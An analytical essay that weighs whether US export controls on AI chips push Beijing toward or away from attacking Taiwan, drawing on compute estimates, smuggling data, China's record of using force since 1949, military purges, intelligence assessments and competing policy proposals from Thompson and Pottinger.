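The proposal would have had a real drawback. Some Chinese designers could still get 7-nanometer chips from TSMC until November 19, 2026, according to a source in AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Washington then cut off most of that access itself. TSMC suspended affected Chinese orders for 16-nanometer and more advanced chips unless the customer had an American license. It generally let these customers order only chips made with much older processes and without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

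Beijing has also started to treat its chip designs as worth protecting. A draft list of export restrictions from October 2026 includes technology for designing AI chips whose parts are stacked or sit side by side on a shared base, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

All this is evidence against China invading to capture TSMC, but it is much weaker evidence against an attack meant to cut off America's chip supply. Hsiao points out that Nvidia's Rubin platform relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, and doubts that American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. A government that hoped to exploit this dependence would first want to end its own dependence on Taiwan. We would therefore expect both a patient government and one preparing for war to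 move Chinese companies away from TSMC.

### The Fudan study

Two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, Shen Yi and Mo Fei, argued for patience in a study they apparently finished in September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip rule. In excerpts translated by ChinaTalk, they predict that American restrictions will create real obstacles for Chinese industry in the short term and give the United States more time to develop AI and advanced manufacturing. In the medium to long term, they expect the restrictions to force China to build a stronger industry and become a rival that is harder to contain.

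This argument is based on how export bans affect Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies already made some substitutes for American products, but struggled to sell them because the American ones were better. When Washington bans American companies from selling to China, it removes that competition, which gives Chinese suppliers customers and the money to improve.

Shen and Mo also doubted that Washington would use its extra time well. American chipmaking had fallen far behind East Asia's, and they thought the roughly $50 billion that Congress had just approved was too little to bring it back. CSIS's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dominance* reports that the American share of world chip manufacturing fell from roughly 40 percent in 1990 to about 12 percent in 2020. Shen and Mo advised Chinese policy analysts to stay composed and patient, and wanted the government to use access to China's market as leverage.

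Four years later, the study looks about half right. Chinese chip designers did gain customers, and Chinese fabs now buy far more Chinese equipment. But Shen and Mo overestimated how reluctant America's allies would be to restrict sales. They noted that Japan had refused to stop selling lithography machines to China, but in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands both restricted sales of some of them. Huawei is also still making only about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so the weak period has lasted longer than "short term" suggests. Shen and Mo gave no date for its end, which makes their prediction hard to prove wrong.

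Shen is a commentator with almost two million followers on the social network Weibo, and he can sound confident in public without having to run a country short of chips. The study shows that the argument for waiting was circulating among Chinese academics before the controls began, but it doesn't show what Xi thinks.

### Cheaper ways to get compute

China can get AI computing power without going to war or relying on Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total at the time. Chinese-designed chips provide less than a third of that.

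| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

Renting supplied the most computing power. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes one deal in which TikTok's owner was to use Nvidia chips equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. But The Online Citizen reports that they often train models in Southeast Asia and then run them on Chinese chips at home. This is plausible because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other and can all be in one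 data center.

Washington can take this remedy away fairly easily, and the November 2026 rule already restricts it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a second channel, in which Chinese companies rent compute from data centers inside the United States. A bill in Congress would let the government restrict both.

Smuggling is harder to stop and measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, more than half of what Huawei makes in 2026. Epoch AI started with public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for exaggeration, scaled them up for undetected smuggling, and combined the result with an estimate based on the number of dealers in China. Trade records also point to large-scale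 smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

Smuggled chips are expensive, but a war would cost far more. The largest case in Epoch AI's data involved $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or some $18,000 each. Dealers can charge up to twice the manufacturer's price, but even at double that $18,000, a million H100-equivalents would cost about $36 billion. By the RAND estimate, a year of severe war with the United States would cost China several trillion dollars. The number of chips dealers can get past the authorities limits smuggling, and China's willingness to pay does little to raise that number.

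Legal imports could have supplied China with much more compute than they did. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the compute of all the chips China could produce in 2026. By Epoch AI's later and higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H200s would provide only a little more compute than the chips Huawei makes that year. China bought far fewer, partly because Beijing refused most of them.

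Distillation reduces how much compute it takes to build a good model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated versions of it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) describes two alleged distillation operations, one by the Chinese company MiniMax with more than 13 million exchanges and one by Moonshot with 3.4 million.

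Chinese developers need the help. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, put together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the earlier example, a fivefold American lead in compute left Chinese models about eight months behind. If distillation halved the compute that the Chinese companies needed, the lag would shrink to

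log 2.5 / log 10 ≈ 0.40 years

or just under five months. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is a poor way to take the lead. It also does nothing for a country that has good models and too few chips to run them on.

Rare earths give Beijing leverage. After China restricted exports of them in 2025, Washington lifted its limits on chip design software and allowed H20 sales again. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so it gained little compute from the bargain. The leverage also did not prevent the new American rules of November 2026.

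Together, these remedies roughly tripled the compute available to Chinese companies but still left China far behind the United States. A war would end most of these remedies, and Chinese companies could lose access within days to the rented chips, which make up more than a third of the total in the table.

### Why waiting may only postpone the danger

The best reply to these arguments is that a China with its own chip industry would have less to lose from a war. When Beijing restricted trade with Taiwan in August 2022, it spared the island's chip industry (National Intelligence University, 2023). If China's need for chips restrained it then, self-sufficiency would remove that restraint. While building its chip industry, Beijing could also prepare for sanctions in general by storing fuel and food and moving its trade and savings out of Western reach. Its apparent patience could therefore be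 preparation for a war in the 2030s.

The importance of chip self-sufficiency depends on how much the silicon shield ever restrained Beijing. Domino Theory found that experts generally agreed China's need for Taiwanese chips no longer protects the island, and some thought it never had. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. If Liu is right, self-sufficiency would not make war much more likely, but Beijing would also have little reason to delay a war until its own chips are ready. The case for waiting would then depend on the other risks of fighting.

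Postponing a war is still worth something, because the reasons for it may disappear. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that new leaders or a political settlement remove the danger, the chance that this happens within eight years is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 percent

Taiwan could also use those years to become harder to invade.

### Acting in 2027, 2030, 2035 or never

A comparison with invented numbers shows which of these considerations matters most. Suppose that China's leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 and a failed attack at −50. Any war also costs them C in lives, trade and chips, whether they win or lose. If their chance of winning is p, war is worth

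100p − 50(1 − p) − C

In most of the cases below, C falls from 60 in 2027 to 55 in 2030 and 45 in 2035, as China comes to depend less on foreign goods. Never attacking is worth 0 except in the last case, where China's leaders expect a much stronger United States to coerce China after 2035 and believe that a war at any of the three dates would prevent this.

| Assumptions | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Never | Best choice |
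|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds stay at 60% | −20 | −15 | −5 | 0 | Never |
| Odds stay at 60%, but C falls to 50 and then 30 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 2035 |
| Odds fall from 60% to 50% and then 40% | −20 | −30 | −35 | 0 | Never |
| Odds stay at 80% | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 2035 |
| Odds fall from 80% to 70% and then 60% | 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 2027 |
| Odds fall from 60% to 50% and then 40%, and peace turns bad | −20 | −30 | −35 | −25 | 2027 |

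Falling odds of success are not enough to make Beijing attack early. If the odds start at 60 percent and fall, attacking in 2027 is better for its leaders than attacking in 2035, but never attacking is better still. They would choose 2027 only if they think their chance of winning now is high, or if they expect peace to become worse than war.

Once war looks worthwhile, the best date depends on whether the odds of winning (p) fall faster than the cost of war (C). In this example, one percentage point of p is worth 1.5, so the drop in C from 60 to 45 offsets a ten-point fall in p. If p falls by more than ten points, 2027 is better than 2035.

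Chips probably account for little of that drop in C. In the earlier calculation, the denied AI chips were worth about a fiftieth of the cost of a war. A fiftieth of 60 is 1.2, which a change of less than one percentage point in the odds would outweigh. Even if full self-sufficiency were worth five times as much, it would reduce C only to 54. At odds of 60 percent, war becomes worthwhile only when C falls below 40. Self-sufficiency in chips could therefore lead a government already close to attacking to go ahead, but only a much broader reduction in the cost of war would create a new window in 2035.

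Impatience could also lead Beijing to attack sooner. If the odds stay at 80 percent, leaders who care as much about 2035 as about the present would do best to wait until then. Leaders who count each year's delay as a 13 percent loss would rather attack in 2027. That discount is steep for a country, but perhaps not for Xi Jinping, who will be 82 in 2035 and, as Sherry Hsiao writes, has tied his personal legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule in his lifetime.

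## China's past uses of force and its conduct since October 2022

Calculations about the best date for a war show what Chinese leaders would do if they held certain beliefs. China's conduct is separate evidence. China has fought over territory many times since 1949, usually when its leaders thought its position was getting worse, and it has had four years to respond to chip denial.

### When China has fought over territory

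In *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2007), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel examined all 23 territorial disputes that the People's Republic had taken part in since 1949. China used force in six of them, 16 times in total, and offered concessions in 17. It gained less than 3 percent of the land it had contested by fighting.

Fravel explains this pattern by China's bargaining power in each dispute, which depends on how much of the disputed land it holds and how well its forces can reach the rest. When a rival seemed to be improving its position, China often attacked, either to seize land or to show that it would not drop its claim. On its land borders it fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which were strong enough to threaten its claims, but not weaker neighbors. It also fought in disputes like the one over Taiwan, where it held little or none of the territory and was especially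 sensitive to any further setback.

The three main crises over Taiwan each followed a political or military change there. In 1954 Washington and Taipei were discussing a defense treaty, and Mao Zedong told the Communist Party's leaders they had to try to stop it. That September, China began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island close to the Chinese coast. Washington and Taipei signed the treaty in December anyway. In 1957 China learned that the United States planned to put nuclear-tipped missiles on Taiwan, and in August 1958 it shelled Jinmen again. Support for independence in Taiwan rose from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994. The third crisis began in July 1995, after Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States. China responded with military exercises and, in March 1996, missile tests that effectively blockaded Taiwan's two key ports.

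Other crises ended without fighting because Washington restrained Taiwan. In 1962 the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek prepared to invade the mainland, and Beijing sent five divisions to the coast. An American ambassador then assured China that the United States would not support an attack. In 1999 and 2002, Taiwanese presidents described the island as a separate state. Washington quickly repeated that it recognized only one China, and Beijing responded only with harsh statements.

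In the 2006 book chapter *Windows and War*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen had already linked China's use of force to the trends its leaders saw. The essay *What Will Drive China to War?* summarizes this research as showing that Beijing attacks when it worries that its enemies are closing in, not when it feels confident about the future. Fravel credits Christensen as an important influence but looks at China's position in the particular dispute rather than in the world.

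If Beijing decides whether to fight based on China's general position, a growing American lead in AI is the kind of trend that has led it to fight before. If it decides based on the local position, that lead matters only when it changes what each side could do around Taiwan, for instance by helping American forces find Chinese ships.

Chip denial could also make Beijing react more strongly to other events. Fravel finds that leaders take a setback in a dispute more seriously when they face threats elsewhere. China attacked India in 1962, a year when it also faced unrest in Xinjiang and Chiang's preparations for an invasion. Similarly, leaders who already think Washington is trying to hold China back could see an arms sale to Taiwan as part of a larger campaign against them.

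### Why the past may mislead about Taiwan

Most of these uses of force were small. Shelling an island or occupying a reef carries far less risk than landing an army on Taiwan, and in all three crises China was mainly sending a signal. If the pattern holds, a Chinese government that felt it was losing ground would be more likely to fire missiles near Taiwan or impose a quarantine than to invade.

The theory also has exceptions. Fravel concedes that it does not explain three assaults on hilltops along the Vietnamese border in the early 1980s, meant to keep pressure on Hanoi. And China sometimes put up with a setback for years. In 1992 Washington authorized the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, its largest arms package for the island since 1979, but the missile crisis did not begin until 1995.

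Since the Korean War, China has avoided direct combat with the United States, partly because it was much weaker. The National Defense University's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* cautions that this restraint might not carry over to Taiwan, which some Chinese regard as a core interest. China is also much stronger now than it was in earlier crises, but it has far more trade to lose. The old cases could therefore lead readers to underestimate or overestimate the chance that China would use force.

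### What the two arguments predict

China's conduct since October 2022 is a rough test of whether the export controls gave Beijing a reason to act soon or to wait. If they pushed Beijing to act soon, the army's deadlines should have been moved earlier, military spending and landing-ship construction should have sped up, and Beijing would have had good reason to keep experienced commanders in place. If they gave Beijing a reason to wait, it should have invested heavily in chipmaking that would take years to pay off, kept its military growing at about the old pace, and tried to calm relations with Washington.

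Beijing would want a stronger army and its own chip industry whether it planned to go to war over Taiwan soon or to wait. Changes in how fast it built them up after October 2022 are therefore more informative than their size.

### Military activity and spending

The best-known deadline, Beijing's 2027 goal for its armed forces, predates the first chip rule and has not changed. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) still gives the end of 2027 as the date by which China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan.

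Chinese military flights near Taiwan have increased greatly since 2020, but the timing of the increases does not match that of the chip controls. According to Taiwan's defense ministry, Chinese military aircraft entered the island's air defense identification zone, a buffer beyond its airspace, about 380 times in 2020, 970 times in 2021 and 1,700 times in 2022. The number stayed at about 1,700 in 2023, the first full year of the controls. It rose above 3,000 in 2024, the year Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, became president.

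China's large exercises have also followed political events:

| Exercise | Date | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| No official name | August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei |
| Joint Sword | April 2023 | A meeting in California between Taiwan's president and the speaker of the US House |
| Joint Sword-2024A | May 2024 | Lai's inauguration |
| Joint Sword-2024B | October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech |
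| No official name (about 90 ships) | December 2024 | Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam, and a new chip rule |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | April 2025 | A speech in which Lai called China a hostile foreign force |
| Justice Mission 2025 | December 2025 | American approval of about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan |

The first exercise came before the controls. After the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, the next named exercise came about six months later each time. Only the deployment of December 2024 came within days of a chip rule, and Lai's trip explains it at least as well. Justice Mission followed an arms sale, the kind of event that had alarmed Beijing in the past. The exercise included live-fire zones, according to 19FortyFive's *The Pentagon's New China Report* (2025).

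Beijing answered the chip rules mainly with trade measures. In 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from important Chinese infrastructure and began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington issued another chip rule.

This is fairly good evidence about what provokes Beijing to make threats, but weaker evidence about what might lead it to war. A government that had secretly decided to attack over chips would have no reason to reveal its motive by holding a military exercise.

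China's official defense budget has grown steadily, by 7.1 percent in 2022 and by 7.2 percent in each of the next three years. The official figures leave out some military costs, so total spending could have accelerated without it showing in the budget.

China's new barges and ships are the strongest sign of preparation for an invasion. In early 2025, photographs showed barges that stand on legs and link up into a long pier, so that ships can unload vehicles before troops have captured a port. This would be very useful for supplying an army on Taiwan. In December 2024 China also launched the *Sichuan*, an unusually large amphibious assault ship. But ships take years to design and build, and the army already had orders to be ready by 2027, so China would probably have built much of this fleet even if it had not been denied chips.

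### The purges of commanders

Xi has also removed many of the people who would command a war. Fravel (2025), in *Is China's Military Ready for War?*, counts more than 20 senior officers from all four services who disappeared from public view or lost their posts after October 2022. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, used to have seven members. The removals continued, and by October 2026 only Xi and one other active member remained on the commission, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026).

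Experts disagree about the purpose of the purges. An article in *China Leadership Monitor* finds more support for the view that most purges are meant to clean up corrupt parts of the army so that it will be ready to fight by 2027. Culver, Czin and Hass (2026), in *Is China's military as strong as it looks?*, think Xi's main aim is complete political control. According to Tirk (2026), China's official newspapers give both reasons, with explanations that include corruption, damage to the army's ability to fight and threats to the Party's control over it.

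Whatever their purpose, the purges have probably made the army less ready for now, because they leave posts empty or filled by less experienced officers. That would be a serious risk for a leader who expected to order an invasion within a year or two, but one who expected a war in the 2030s could accept a few years of lower readiness in return for more loyal and competent commanders.

But Beijing has gone to war with an unready army before. Fravel, in a passage that Vandenbroeck reproduces, points out that China entered the Korean War in 1950 after years of civil war had devastated the country, attacked India in 1962 soon after purging its most senior officer, and sent an ill-prepared army into Vietnam in 1979. Chinese leaders saw these as wars of necessity, according to the essay as quoted by the National Security Journal. The purges are therefore good evidence that Xi was not planning an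 early war of choice, but much weaker evidence of how he would respond if he thought he was losing Taiwan for good.

### Chip investment and diplomacy

China's investment in chips fits the case for waiting better than the case for acting soon. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its main chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. This phase is planned to last 15 years. Such a long-term fund is of little use to a country that expects to fight in 2027, since a war would cut off the foreign tools its chipmakers need. But the first phase dates from 2014, so chip denial strengthened an existing policy.

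Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, sees similar patience in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. The government is building railways and industrial parks there and expanding an airport three kilometers from Taiwanese-held territory. Liu reasons that a state expecting war soon would instead spend on mobilization and hardening its defenses. The argument has some force, but military planes could also use the airport, and the provincial officials building the railways probably do not know Xi's war plans.

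Beijing has also tried to improve relations with Washington. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and received Xi in Washington in September. The Straits Times reported that after the September meeting Trump said only that Taiwan had come up and that Xi understood the American position. Since the May visit, Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, calling it a "negotiating chip."

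The delayed arms sale makes 2026 hard to interpret. In Fravel's theory, weaker American support for Taiwan improves China's position in the dispute and makes force less likely. Washington also loosened its chip rules in January 2026. If Beijing was calmer that year, the delayed sale, the looser chip rules, or the purges could explain it.

The calm since October 2022 has also been only relative. The Council on Foreign Relations describes expanding Chinese coast guard operations, which would be useful practice for a quarantine. In October 2026 Beijing imposed sanctions on ministers from Paraguay and Belize over their countries' ties to Taiwan. Jennifer Kavanagh, in *How China will squeeze, not seize, Taiwan*, expects more of this and thinks China's patient policy and modest record of fighting abroad make gradually increasing pressure more likely than an invasion. Fravel (2024) likewise argues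 that Beijing would consider major military action only if it concluded that every other way to advance unification or prevent independence had failed.

### What American officials say about Beijing's intentions

In the March assessment that found no Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, the American intelligence agencies named three things Beijing would almost certainly weigh in deciding whether to use force: its army's readiness, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026). They did not list chip denial, though they did not present the list as complete. Their discussion of Taiwan mentions chips only as something the United States could lose in a war.

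In describing relations with Washington, the American agencies also say that Beijing sometimes reduces tension to "buy time to strengthen its position," and that it is speeding up efforts to rely less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. This is the closest they come to the argument that Beijing has reason to wait, although they don't connect it to the timing of a war.

The public assessment calls for some caution. According to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the agencies did not explain their reasoning and published the assessment while Trump was taking a softer tone toward China. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that their conclusion contradicts a widespread belief about 2027.

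The Pentagon had sounded more worried in December 2025. It wrote that China was refining several ways to force unification, including an invasion, missile and air strikes, and possibly a blockade, and that its army had practiced essential parts of them in 2024. It also noted that Chinese leaders had dropped the phrase "peaceful unification" from several important statements in 2024 and 2025, although China's Taiwan Affairs Office said the policy had not changed. The two assessments are compatible, because the Pentagon was mostly describing what China could do and the intelligence agencies were mostly describing what it intended.

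The Pentagon reports that in 2024 Chinese officials condemned the export controls, along with arms sales to Taiwan and barriers to Chinese electric cars, as attempts to suppress China's development. Beijing seems to see chip denial as part of a wider effort to contain China. This fits the idea that the controls make other disputes worse, but the Pentagon does not say that they have brought an attack closer.

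The Straits Times reported that the American officials who doubted in October 2026 that China would invade before 2028 expected the danger to grow if Lai or his party won the 2028 election. One official added that China was believed to have learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly, and that it still lacked too much of what it would need. The officials' reasons for expecting a delay and a greater danger later concern the army and Taiwanese politics.

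### Surveys and forecasts

Outside experts are more worried, but their worry has not consistently risen when Washington tightened its chip controls. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks strategists every year whether China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. About 70 percent said it would in late 2022, 50 percent a year later and 65 percent in late 2024. The drop came just after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023. The respondents change from year to year, so small changes in the results mean little.

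These figures are also not probabilities of war. If 65 percent of experts put the chance of an attack at 55 percent and the rest put it at 10 percent, most will say an attack is likely, but the average forecast of the whole group is about 39 percent.

The think tank CSIS published a survey of American and Taiwanese experts in January 2024. About nine in ten of the Americans thought China was able to quarantine Taiwan, but only about a quarter thought it was able to invade. Survey questions that mention only "force" can therefore combine very different fears.

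Forecasters who expect an attack seldom give chip denial as the reason. FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) warns that China's ambitions could run into limits at home, leading its leaders to gamble on a crisis to stay in power. In *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024), Erickson and Collins predict that Beijing will probably try to annex the island before 2030 unless the United States does much more to deter it. They think China would want to capture Taiwan's industry intact, but they treat chips mainly as something the rest of the world would lose. An August 2022 essay quoted in Hot Air's *The coming war over Taiwan* (2022) comes closer, listing the "strangling" of Huawei with slowing growth and hostile neighbors among the pressures that could lead Xi to gamble.

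McKinney and Harris are the clearest exception, because the weakening of the silicon shield is one of their four reasons to expect an invasion. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also describe how chips could lead to war, but they expect politics to matter more. Another article in China Leadership Monitor describes the opposite view, that Chinese leaders keep to long-term priorities and do not see their army as a shrinking asset they must use soon.

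Chip denial may still matter even though few forecasters mention it, since most of them study armies and politics and may know little about compute. But if the controls had become a leading motive for war, American intelligence agencies would probably look for signs of it, and they have reported none in their public assessments.

### Copeland's warning, four years later

In August 2022 Dale Copeland warned that China might seize Taiwan at once if it expected Washington to cut off its access to the island's chips. Two months later Washington cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips. China has not invaded or blockaded Taiwan since then, so the controls have not had the effect his warning might suggest.

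However, Copeland was writing about the loss of Taiwan's high-tech chips in general, and China could still buy many of them after October 2022. The four years since then are strong evidence against the idea that any serious chip restriction would provoke an attack, but they don't show how Beijing would respond to a total cutoff.

So far Beijing has responded to the loss of AI chips by trying to make its own. If Chinese leaders stopped believing this would work, their restraint since 2022 would be a much poorer guide to what they would do next.

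### How much four years without a war can prove

A period without war is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that one person put the chance of an attack within ten years of the first chip rule at 75 percent, roughly the level that McKinney and Harris suggest, and another put it at 20 percent. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through the first four years without an attack is

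0.25^(4/10) ≈ 57 percent

for the first person and

0.80^(4/10) ≈ 91 percent

for the second. Someone who began by finding the two forecasts equally believable should now give the higher one a weight of 57/(57 + 91), or about 39 percent. Four years without an attack have made the alarming forecast less likely, but by no means refuted it.

Beijing's preparations have not visibly sped up, which adds a little to this evidence. We cannot see what Beijing would have done without the export controls. During the same years it dealt with a weak economy, watched the West sanction Russia, purged its generals and faced a new president in Taipei. Any of these could have hidden the effect of chip denial. For example, the controls might have made Xi more eager to act while the state of the army made him less able to, and the public record would then look much the same as if the controls had no effect.

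Xi and a few colleagues would decide in secret whether to act on Taiwan. If they discussed chips and Taiwan together, outsiders might not learn of it for decades. Fravel could reconstruct Mao's reasons for the 1954 shelling because Chinese officials and historians later published accounts of the meetings.

Smuggling and the legal sales that Washington reopened also made the controls milder than "denial" suggests. Beijing has had only about two weeks to respond to the rule of November 19, 2026. The pressure from chip denial may not have peaked, because the relative gap in compute will be widest around 2028 if Chinese companies lose access to foreign memory and smuggled chips. Taiwan's next presidential election is in January 2028, so if China attacked that year, it would be hard to tell whether chips contributed to the decision.

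## How tighter or looser export rules would change the incentive

Whether denying China AI chips raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan depends on what Washington would do instead. It could tighten controls on both chips and the tools to make them, allow sales of chips but not tools, allow unrestricted sales of both, or allow chip sales only as long as China leaves Taiwan alone. The table compares each policy with the rules of early December 2026.

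| Policy | China's odds in a later war | What a war would cost China | Value of continued peace to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chips and tools | Lower | Lower, because it has fewer imports left to lose | Lower |
| Chips but not tools | Higher | Higher, and for longer | Higher, if Beijing wants the chips more than the tools |
| Free sales | Highest | Higher while China still relies on foreign suppliers | Highest |
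| Chips on condition of peace | Higher | Higher, and a quarantine would cost more too | Higher, if Beijing trusts the offer |

None of these policies weakens every reason Beijing has to attack Taiwan. Those that give it more to gain from peace also tend to strengthen its military.

### Tighter controls on chips and tools

Washington has been moving in this direction. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in November on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Supporters of strict controls include McGuire, Bresnick and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei compared selling H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in an interview quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

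The main aim of the export rules is to keep China's AI, and therefore its army, weaker. Bresnick cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. The army wanted AI to coordinate drone swarms, pick out targets and speed up decisions, perhaps to make up for inexperienced officers. Models from DeepSeek, which trains on American chips, appear repeatedly in the documents. Bresnick concedes that some of these uses, such as recognizing objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips, and describes export controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time.

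If the United States and Taiwan used that time to strengthen the island's defenses, an invasion would become less likely to succeed. But Beijing could foresee this, which would give it a reason to act before the defenses were ready.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the best policy depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, controls could stop China from using it on a large scale. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips, and the controls will have cost American companies sales for little benefit. This reasoning is sensible for judging who will lead in AI but less helpful for judging the risk of war. Controls would hold China back most if powerful AI arrived soon, which is also when a China without chips would have the most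 reason to act on Taiwan quickly.

### Thompson's case for keeping China dependent on Taiwan

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, wants the United States to sell China chips but not the tools to make them. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), he argued that China has held back partly because its position improves every year, which makes waiting prudent. If the United States developed AI that mattered in war while China was cut off from AI chips, he wrote, moving sooner would become prudent, especially because American AI depends on chips from Taiwan. In January 2026 he added that missiles could destroy TSMC's fabs without an invasion, and that destroying them would be China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage.

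Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made by TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products, but Washington would close the loopholes in its export ban on chipmaking tools. Huawei would still use SMIC, but for fewer chips and with less urgency, and China would again have more to lose from a war over Taiwan. The United States would also subsidize its own fabs to rely less on the island. Thompson admits that this plan would free China to advance in AI, and he finds parts of it distasteful or even dangerous.

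The plan relies on making China dependent on Taiwan's AI chips again and on reducing Beijing's fear of American AI. Renewed dependence would add little to the cost of a war, because by the earlier estimate the denied chips were worth only about a fiftieth of that cost. Chips also last for years, so if China bought three million H200s and lost 10 percent of them a year, about 2.2 million would still work after three years of war. Reducing Beijing's fear could do much more to prevent a war, but only if Beijing has that fear, and there is little public sign of it.

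### Pottinger's case for restricting tools

Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, also wants to keep China reliant on imported chips for longer. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), he calls this policy "constrainment." The aim is more to stop China from dominating chipmaking, as the oil exporters' group OPEC once dominated oil, than to cut off its supply of chips. Washington and its allies would restrict exports of chipmaking machines, including those for many older kinds of chips, and of the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has bought parts from American, European and Japanese companies.

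Pottinger doubts that Beijing fears losing Taiwan's chips, and thinks chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade. But before attacking, Xi would have to believe that China could manage the economic shock, and he might be less confident of that if China still needed foreign chips.

Thompson and Pottinger agree about restricting chipmaking tools but not about restricting AI chips. Pottinger would keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and supercomputers, and he considers the October 2022 rules a good starting point. He also wants to prolong China's dependence on imported chips, which is mostly a dependence on ordinary ones. China imports so many of these that losing them would hurt it more than losing AI chips.

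Washington gives up some leverage when it restricts tools, as Pham and Scholten warned. Pottinger accepts that export controls usually delay a rival rather than stop it.

Controls on chipmaking tools would be most dangerous if combined with a ban on chips. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because it could neither buy oil nor make enough synthetic fuel. China would be in a similar position if it could neither buy AI chips nor expect to make good ones, though chips aren't used up as oil is. Selling chips while withholding tools would avoid this, because China could still buy the chips it needed.

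### Whether Beijing would accept dependence

Bresnick's main objection to selling chips is that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. Chinese leaders know that the United States could stop sales at any time, so a pause in the controls doesn't change their plans. They let companies use American chips for the most demanding work while paying for a domestic industry to replace those chips. In Bresnick's view, stricter controls would do little to speed up China's chip program but would slow its AI development.

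China had set aside large subsidies for chips years before the broad controls on AI chips began in 2022. Pottinger notes that one 2017 estimate put those subsidies at about $160 billion, and that Xi complained in 2018 that others controlled China's key technologies.

The H200 tested what Beijing would do when it could buy better chips. In July 2026, Beijing was considering letting companies import 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026). *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, less than a tenth of the number companies had wanted.

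Chinese companies were thus eager to depend on Nvidia, but their government was not. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was instead almost certainly a way to bargain for better chips, because China was so short of compute. That explanation became less convincing when Beijing kept refusing most deliveries after Washington offered the much stronger H200, though Beijing might still have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

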